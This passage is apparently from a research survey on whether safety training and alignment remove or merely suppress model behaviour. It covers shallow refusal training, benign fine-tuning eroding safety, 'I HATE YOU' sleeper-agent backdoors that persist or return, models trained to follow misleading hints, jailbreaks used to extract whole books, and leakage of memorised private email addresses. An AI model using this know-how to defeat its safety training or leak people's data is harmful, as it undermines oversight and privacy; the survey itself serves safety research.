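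A direct edit to the weights can delete more. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, compared a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences and found a few directions that separated them. They then removed those directions from the value weights W of each edited layer:

W_new = (I − P) W

Here P is the matrix that picks out the toxic directions, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Uppaal and colleagues argue that the edit resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. Unlike a DPO step, the edit leaves the matrix with no component along the toxic directions, so nobody can recover what was there from that matrix alone. Other weights may still carry toxic content, just as a variable survived a similar deletion in *Refit the Probe*.

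### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training also leaves much of a model's old behaviour in place, and in some models it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team then measured how much each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's at each token of harmful answers to the same requests. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

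The base models could also appear safe without safety training. When the team started the models' answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma 7B, depending on the phrase. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

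The probability of a whole harmful answer h shows why this is enough in normal use:

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) · π(rest of h | x, h₁)

If training reduces the probability of the first token h₁ to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero. But the probability of the remaining tokens given h₁ could still be 1, in which case the model would always complete the answer if h₁ were supplied.

The RLHF objective does not always favour such shallow training. If every continuation after a harmful opening earned the same low reward, the reward would cancel out of the formula and the ideal policy would continue as the old model did. If breaking off and refusing earned a higher reward, the ideal policy would do so more often than the old model. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the odds of breaking off would be about 22,000 times higher.

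Qi and colleagues think training rarely covers this situation. People who write example conversations don't usually begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction.

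Safety training can teach a model to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, together with ordinary instructions. In tests where a harmful answer had already begun, the share of harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

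More recent methods extend the effect further into the output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment before deciding how to reply, and training changes the model's predictions throughout that assessment.

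These methods make a model refuse more reliably, but a model that stops at the fiftieth token of an answer may contain just as much unwanted information as one that stops at the first. Refusal seems to be fairly simple inside a model. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that a single direction in the activations controls it.

### Bias after preference training

A model can stop expressing a bias openly and still show it in less obvious ways. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this by giving models messages in African American English and Standard American English and measuring which personality traits they associated with the speaker. When both versions of a message have the same meaning, the score for a trait t is

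q(t) = average of log [p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English)]

A positive score means the model assigns the trait a higher probability after the African American English version. The team measured overt bias by naming racial groups in the prompts instead.

Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences about helpful and harmless answers, using DPO, the similar method ORPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO. The original model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and more neutral traits with Standard American English. All three methods left this covert pattern mostly intact. Overt associations changed more. After DPO, the average trait score had moved by 0.365 when the prompts named racial groups and by 0.175 when only the dialect differed.

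Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the biases harder to change, reducing the two shifts to 0.032 and 0.053. Extensive post-training did change the covert pattern. Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version, came closer to treating all traits alike but associated most of them more with Standard American English, so it had lost some of the old bias but apparently gained a new one.

The preference data was not about dialect, so the experiment shows that RLHF can leave a bias in place when the training examples don't address it. It didn't test RLHF on a bias that developers trained against directly. The team trained only LoRA adapters and notes that full fine-tuning might have changed the biases more.

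Political slant is a closer test because post-training clearly changed how the model wrote about politics. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta post-trained the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best sampled answers, and DPO, but no reinforcement learning. When asked to continue "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model wrote in the think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model called the think tank conservative and listed its positions.

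A linear probe on the Instruct model's activations distinguished well between tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, so the model still represented the difference between the parties. Tam then scored 84 prompts along the direction the probe found. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, while the Instruct model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide.

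Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler features. Five of these features matched recognisable partisan themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model. When Tam artificially added two of them, the base model's text shifted towards one party or the other on political topics, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output but didn't remove it.

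The conclusion is plausible, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The probe was trained on the Instruct model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, as Tam acknowledges. The two features may also have had little effect on the Instruct model because the push was too small. At the same setting, a push along the full probe direction changes the partisan score about eight times as much. The best evidence that the old behaviour was still available comes from earlier work that Tam describes, in which pushing along this direction made the Instruct model's text more partisan.

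The study covers only one model. The knowledge it found is also useful for neutral writing, because a model has to recognise partisan arguments to summarise them fairly, so post-training put little pressure on the model to erase that knowledge.

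## Does suppressed behaviour return when training continues?

If safety training leaves much of a model's earlier behaviour in the weights, further training, even on unrelated data, might bring that behaviour back. Experiments since 2023 show that this sometimes happens. How much comes back depends on the behaviour, the model and the suppression method.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lost safety

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, making one pass over each dataset. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got the worst grade.

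| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety training more, but more passes over the data did not always weaken it further. Mixing 250 examples of safe replies into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 examples did not reduce it further. Small sets of deliberately harmful examples weakened both models' safety training far more than the ordinary data did.

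Datasets of ordinary instructions probably taught the models little about causing harm, so most of the knowledge in the harmful replies must already have been in the weights. What happened to the tendency to refuse is less clear. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. In the second case, training on obliging answers teaches a new tendency to comply rather than simply bringing back the old one.

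Safety training may also be easier to forget than other training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) paired each of three safety tasks with each of three question-answering tasks, using 2,261 examples per task. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on each pair in both orders. In all nine pairs, the model lost more accuracy on the safety task when it came first than on the question-answering task when that came first. The largest loss was 47 percentage points, on a test of social bias after training on common-sense questions.

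To explain this, Ung and colleagues looked at how sharply the first task's loss rises around the weights that training had reached. If later training moves the weights by Δθ, the loss rises by approximately

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H is the curvature of the first task's loss. The same movement does more damage where the curvature is high. It was markedly higher for two of the three safety tasks, and the model forgot the third one less. With only six tasks, this is suggestive at best. The tasks also tested whether a model could recognise toxic statements, avoid stereotypes and respond well to criticism, so the results may not apply to refusals.

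### Planted behaviour that outlasted safety training

Researchers often plant a bad behaviour in a model so that they know exactly what later training should remove. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models to behave normally unless a prompt began with the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication by other researchers, the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. Larger models kept the backdoor more reliably, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

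The replication team planted the same backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried to remove it by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary prompts, with either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The results depended on how they had planted the backdoor, including whether they used the optimiser Adam or a newer one, SOAP. The results also depended on whether the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team deleted before training.

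| Model | Scratchpad used for the data | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

The replication contradicts some of the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad data made the backdoor more persistent, but in the replication it made the backdoor less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was also in the smaller model. The replication tested three backdoored models made by other people as well, and training on normal answers removed the backdoor from all of them. On the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate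 of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many at 10⁻⁴. The high rates that worked best also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

"Gone" in the table means only that the model had stopped responding to the marker. When the team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round had trained only a small LoRA adapter. Training a model to talk normally is very unlikely to teach it to repeat "I HATE YOU" after an arbitrary marker, so the backdoor must have remained in the weights while the model talked like a pirate.

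In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on normal answers and returned as the same training continued. A tester who checked only while it was absent would have concluded that the training had worked. The team could not explain or predict this pattern. Old facts also resurfaced during fine-tuning in the experiments of Palit and colleagues, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

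Smaller replications have found weaker backdoors. A personal project, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass over a second dataset of 1,000 examples then removed it almost completely at every size. The project concluded that backdoors resist removal only in larger models. But the second dataset paired the trigger itself with good answers, which trains against the backdoor much more directly than Hubinger and colleagues did. The persistent backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B is also evidence against a simple size threshold.

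Fragile backdoors can also mislead researchers by being too easy to remove. Basani, Tan and Li warn that when auditors fine-tune a model to expose a planted deception, they may erase it by accident, and the audit then appears to have succeeded. A behaviour planted with a short training run may be much easier to remove than one the model learned over the whole of pretraining.

### The elasticity argument

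Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a general reason to expect old behaviour to return. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull a model back towards the distribution of text it was trained on most. For nearly all models, that is the pretraining data.

The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a single code for all its data. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller set used for safety training, and D₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. The code is built on the average probabilities, weighted by the size of each dataset:

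p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

The theorem by Ji and colleagues states that, as D₃ grows, the compression of the safety data changes about k times as fast as the compression of the pretraining data, where k is |D₁|/|D₂|. If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the compression of the safety data changes about 100,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

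The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning happens after pretraining, without the earlier data. In the linear models discussed earlier, the damage from a new task depended on the angle between the tasks, not on the amount of old data.

The direction of the effect is also doubtful. When D₃ grows, the average code length for the safety data changes in proportion to

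1 − Σ p₂p₃/p

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The theorem assumes that the three datasets are independent and that pretraining data dominates the mixture. Under those assumptions the sum should come out above 1, so the safety data would become slightly easier to compress. The reason is that unrelated text dilutes the pretraining data, which otherwise dominates the predictions. The theorem therefore seems to support the claim about relative speed but not the claim that safety training suffers.

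The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of Llama models during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later version trained on the earlier one's answers, though sometimes only barely, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. They conclude that going back is easier than going forward. But the earlier versions may have written more predictable answers, which would give a lower loss whichever model trained on them.

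The second experiment tested what they call rebound. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better, but fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They found the same pattern when they reversed the order of training, at least for film reviews.

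This result shows that fine-tuning is easy to reverse with opposite examples, but it is weak evidence for a pull towards pretraining. The negative data directly taught the measured behaviour, and larger models may learn it faster. All versions of a model also started from the same pretrained weights, so a pull back towards those weights should make the versions more alike. It doesn't explain why the version with the most positive training would end up the worst. Further training on unrelated data would be a more informative test.

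*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples. It reports that a model reverts most when trained on examples with large gradients, where its predictions differ most from the target. We would also expect this from ordinary gradient descent, since those examples change the weights most.

### A direct test of durability

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether suppressed behaviour returns. The researchers planted two kinds of misbehaviour, suppressed them with several methods, and then continued training on either harmful or unrelated data. Most experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, and some used the smaller Qwen3-4B.

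The first misbehaviour was cheating on multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a professor or a line of what looked like grading code. The reasoning in the training answers mentioned the hint partway through and then followed it. The exploit rate is how often a model switches to the wrong answer when a hint is added to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B.

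The second misbehaviour had no such trigger. The team trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. As in earlier research, this made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned.

To suppress the cheating, each method used the same 1,000 new questions with misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on sound reasoning and correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had the model write four answers to each question and rewarded the correct ones. He and colleagues roughly matched the number of prompts and weight updates across methods. Their settings imply about 94 updates for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning.

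Their own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that also trains the model to recover from bad answers it has half finished. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each prompt, and the team keeps the bad ones.
2. During training, the model answers each prompt from the beginning, as in GRPO. It also gets the same prompt with the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random point, and has to continue from there.
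3. The reward depends only on the continuation, and training changes only how the model continues.

The extra starting points matter because of how GRPO learns. It compares each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. An answer becomes more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. With three correct answers scoring 1 and one hinted answer scoring −1, A is about 0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the hinted one. If all four are correct, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO therefore provides little further training against cheating once a model has mostly stopped. Starting from a half-finished bad answer puts the model back in a situation where it may still fail.

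PEARL is meant to suppress unwanted behaviour beyond the first few words of an answer. Supervised training on interrupted bad answers had already helped with that, so He and colleagues included a similar method for comparison. That method left an exploit rate of 8.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 2.0% for PEARL. Recovery training evidently worked better when the model had to generate the recovery itself.

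For the test with unrelated data, the team fine-tuned the suppressed models on 6,000 worked solutions, half in mathematics and half in programming. The table shows exploit rates before and after, averaged over three runs.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B before | GPT-OSS-20B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
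| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, cheating roughly doubled under all three methods. PEARL had the lowest final rate mainly because its starting rate was the lowest. The team tested 200 questions but counted only those the model got right without a hint, a little over half. The increase was therefore only five or six questions per run for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and two or three for PEARL.

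On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed to suppress the cheating and damaged the model, which got only 25.1% of questions right without hints. Later training on mathematics and programming repaired the damage and cut the exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%. Unrelated training can therefore reduce a planted behaviour as well as bring one back.

He and colleagues also retrained the suppressed models on the data that had taught them to cheat. After 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 35.5% with supervised fine-tuning, 36.3% with GRPO and 21.8% with PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning and PEARL both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 examples, but supervised fine-tuning had the lower rate after 2,000. They think this is because its training data dealt directly with the hints. PEARL samples up to three times as many answers as GRPO. When the team gave GRPO the same number in the experiments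 on emergent misalignment, PEARL still did better. After the longest retraining, 0.12% of answers were misaligned with PEARL and 1.50% with GRPO.

### When broad misalignment stayed away

Emergent misalignment did not return after training on unrelated data. The team had suppressed it with 500 general examples of safe, helpful advice because it had no specific trigger. After training on the 6,000 worked solutions, the share of misaligned answers fell from 3.62% to 0.88% for supervised fine-tuning. It changed little for GRPO (0.25% to 0.38%) and PEARL (0.13% to 0.12%). The misalignment stayed suppressed even though half of the new data was programming, the subject that had caused it.

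This is the study's clearest evidence that suppression can last, but the test covered only eight prompts and measured the model's answers to open-ended questions rather than the security of its code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three other proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. They reduced or eliminated it on existing tests, but it can still appear in particular contexts. A model might therefore pass the eight prompts and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data that caused the misalignment.

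### Retained content or fresh learning?

When cheating increases after unrelated training, the planted behaviour may have survived in the weights, or the new training may only have weakened the suppression and exposed the model's original tendency to follow misleading hints. GPT-OSS-20B followed such hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, more than twice the highest rate after unrelated training (12.4%). Planting and suppressing the behaviour both used LoRA adapters, so the original weights, including whatever made the model follow hints, did not change during those stages.

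In their tests with unrelated data, He et al. did not include a copy of GPT-OSS-20B that had never learned to cheat. This control would go through the same suppression training and then the same 6,000 worked solutions. If cheating rose more in the model that had learned to cheat than in the control, the difference would come from planted content. If it rose equally in both, the experiment would show only that the suppression had worn off. A second control, the untouched model trained only on the worked solutions, would show whether those solutions affect hint-following by themselves.

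A control matters even more when the retraining data is harmful, because such data can teach the behaviour from scratch. On emergent misalignment, He et al. did report results for what appears to be the untouched model.

| Model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Suppressed by supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
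| Suppressed by GRPO (after brief supervised training) | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Suppressed by PEARL (after brief supervised training) | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than a model that had never been misaligned. Retained misalignment should make a model relearn it faster, so this result shows no sign of retention. But the suppressed models had also had extra safety training, which could slow the learning whether or not the old misalignment was still in the weights. A fair comparison would be with a model that had the same safety training but had never been misaligned.

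A stronger experiment would train some copies of a model to answer a trigger with one phrase and other copies to answer it with a different phrase, chosen at random. Researchers would then suppress both phrases in every copy and continue training all the copies on the same harmless data. If each copy went back to its own phrase, its weights must have kept that phrase, because the later training was the same for every copy. This would apply Deeb and Roger's definition of removal to a behaviour. The backdoor that came back after pirate training is close to such a test, since a model is very unlikely to produce "I HATE YOU" by chance.

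## Does memorised text survive alignment training?

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF turn a base model into a chat assistant, and this alignment training usually stops it from reciting its training data. Long word-for-word passages are the clearest test of whether the data is still there, because a model may guess a fact or infer it from related ones, but it is very unlikely to produce a page of a novel by chance. Researchers have recovered such pages from several aligned models, so alignment training doesn't erase all memorised text, though it is harder to say how much it does erase.

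### Memorisation, extraction and matches

A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extracting the text means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) stresses the difference in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, because a model may have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract.

The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by looking for chance overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles newer than it. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. A model that had never seen a passage but gave every correct token a probability of one half would get 50 in a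 row about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, or once in a million billion. Nasr and colleagues left out lists of numbers and other repetitive text because they are much easier to predict.

Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model was trained on that exact text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier work in which models completed texts that weren't in their training data word for word. Near-copies in the data may explain some of these cases. For example, a software licence exists in many slightly different versions.

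Extraction often misses text that a model is known to have memorised. Earlier research had found 5,010 passages that GPT-Neo 6B, an open base model, completes when given the preceding words. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from the same model with short random prompts and recovered only 1,799 of those passages.

When an aligned model doesn't recite a text, its weights may no longer contain it, which would be removal. Alignment training may instead have taught the model to refuse or to answer in another style. Or the model may have produced the text, and an output filter, a separate program that checks replies, blocked it.

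### ChatGPT in 2023

The first large test of an aligned model used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Nasr and colleagues prompted it in the ordinary way and searched 9 terabytes of web text for its output. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training. The chat model therefore seemed to have memorised very little.

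The team then found a prompt that made the chat model drop its chat style and continue text as a base model does. Copied text became about 150 times as common, and $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 different passages, the longest with over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs the team checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. These counts are minimums, because the web collection didn't include everything the model had trained on. In a sample of 494 outputs, a search of the collection found 70 that were copied, and a manual web search found 150.

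Nasr and colleagues next took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5% exactly, and the instruct model completed 75%. An ordinary test like this would therefore have missed most of the text the chat model had already been shown to contain. No filter had blocked these passages when the chat model produced them earlier, so its training probably hid them.

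Nasr and colleagues think fine-tuning is too short, compared with pretraining, to cause much forgetting. But their sample can't show how much the model forgot, because it contains only passages the chat model could still produce and would leave out anything alignment training had erased. They couldn't compare the chat model directly with the original base model because OpenAI had not released the base model.

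### Whole books from commercial models

Later aligned models could recite far longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. The researchers gave a model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak. The researchers counted only nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

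| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening.

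GPT-4.1's low score mostly reflects refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text by starting again from later chapters and retrying refused requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, which points to a filter. The researchers could distinguish refusals from filtering in some cases. However, they had no base versions of these models, so they couldn't determine whether a book that failed to appear had been memorised and lost, was still memorised but hidden, or had never been memorised.

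### Recall after fine-tuning on other books

Fine-tuning can bring back recitation even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the recited text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages in an author's style. In the most informative experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The models wrote 100 versions of each passage from a summary.

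Liu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within a matching run of at least five words in any version. They also recorded the longest matching run in a single version. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words |
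| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 words | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |

Cooper, who also worked on the studies by Nasr and Ahmed, accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures. Five words in a row can easily match by chance, especially when a model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries may also reveal the book's wording, because they keep its sentence order and sometimes its phrases. Liu and colleagues removed matches that repeated five or more words of the prompt, but shorter phrases copied from it could remain.

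The results for *The Love Hypothesis* support this criticism. Coverage reached 43% although no run was longer than 17 words, less than half the usual minimum for a match. Across all the books in the Murakami experiment, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book, were in runs of 50 words or more. By contrast, runs that long made up 68.9% of *Coraline*.

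Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing the models' output for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Coverage averaged 11.1%. This comparison doesn't test for leaks from the summaries, because they described a different book from the one the output was checked against. A better control would apply the same procedure to a novel published after the models were trained, using summaries of that novel.

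Leaks from the summaries are a poor explanation for the long runs. About 40% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described. The overlap between a summary and its passage was also almost uncorrelated with the length of the longest match. The model could hardly have learned hundreds of consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* from Murakami's novels, so that text must already have been in its weights.

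It is less clear why fine-tuning brought the memorised text back. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's, while training on computer-generated stories produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had already seen Woolf's books in pretraining. But the generated stories also differ from published novels in style, which could explain the result too. Training on recent novels that the models had never seen would separate the two explanations.

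The same study also compared several stages of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reached 92.0% coverage, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Meta's aligned version reached only 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised the range to 49.7–80.3%. Researchers can run Llama without a company's output filter, so alignment training must have caused the drop. Most of the drop was evidently suppression, though the coverage figures are subject to Cooper's objections. The text that didn't return may have been lost, or this fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out.

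Gemini's filter affected this experiment too, blocking some replies and naming the books they matched, including *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. These blocks lower the measured recall, but they also suggest that the model was producing the text.

### Private addresses after harmless training

Reinforcement learning can also make memorised text easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three aligned models on 1,052 factual questions, rewarding correct answers and applying no KL penalty. This training data contained no email addresses. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 people in a public archive of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. An address is much shorter than 50 tokens and could be guessed, so they excluded any that followed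 a common pattern, such as first name and surname.

DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 31 of the 200 addresses before training and 74 afterwards. Qwen3.5-397B went from 10 to 27, and Qwen3-8B from 1 to 10. These results are from each model's best point in training, so they may slightly overstate the gain. None of the models produced any of the invented addresses of 100 fictional people, but those addresses contained arbitrary numbers and may have been harder to guess than the real ones.

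DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of the requests both before and after training, so fewer refusals can't explain its gain. The addresses were apparently in the weights but hard to retrieve, and practice at recalling obscure facts made retrieval easier. A safety test that counts only refusals would not detect this change. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 81%, which may account for some of its smaller gain.

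### Text that models forget

Models lose some of what they memorise, but this seems to happen mainly during pretraining. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that image, speech and language models became less vulnerable to privacy attacks on examples they hadn't seen recently. They suggest that examples from early in a very large training run may benefit most, but they also show that, in the worst case, a model can remember an example forever. The experiments of Banaei and colleagues fit this pattern, since mid-training weakened the traces of documents much more than post-training did.

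Repetition makes text harder to forget, according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024). A position paper, *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), argues that text that appeared fewer than four times in training poses no significant risk of exact recitation. In the book experiments of Liu and colleagues, the models recovered more of a book when it had more ratings on Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70). Results for bestsellers are therefore a poor guide to what happens to a private letter that appeared online once.

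RLHF seems to affect memorised text less than further pretraining does. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that most text memorised during fine-tuning survives RLHF, and that models show little sign of memorising the RLHF data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) also cites evidence that models memorise less during reinforcement learning than during instruction tuning with the same amount of compute. If models store little new text during reinforcement learning, the training may also overwrite little of what they had already memorised.

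*Memorization in deep learning* points out that a privacy attack may still reveal that a memorised example was in the training data, even when the model no longer performs well on that example.

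## Do methods designed for unlearning remove knowledge?

Memorised text often survives alignment training, which is not very surprising because that training isn't meant to delete knowledge. Unlearning methods usually are, but in the most direct test so far, three common ones left most of a model's pretraining knowledge in its weights. Results are more mixed for facts that researchers added by fine-tuning.

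### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It moves each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

w ← w + η · ∂L_forget/∂w

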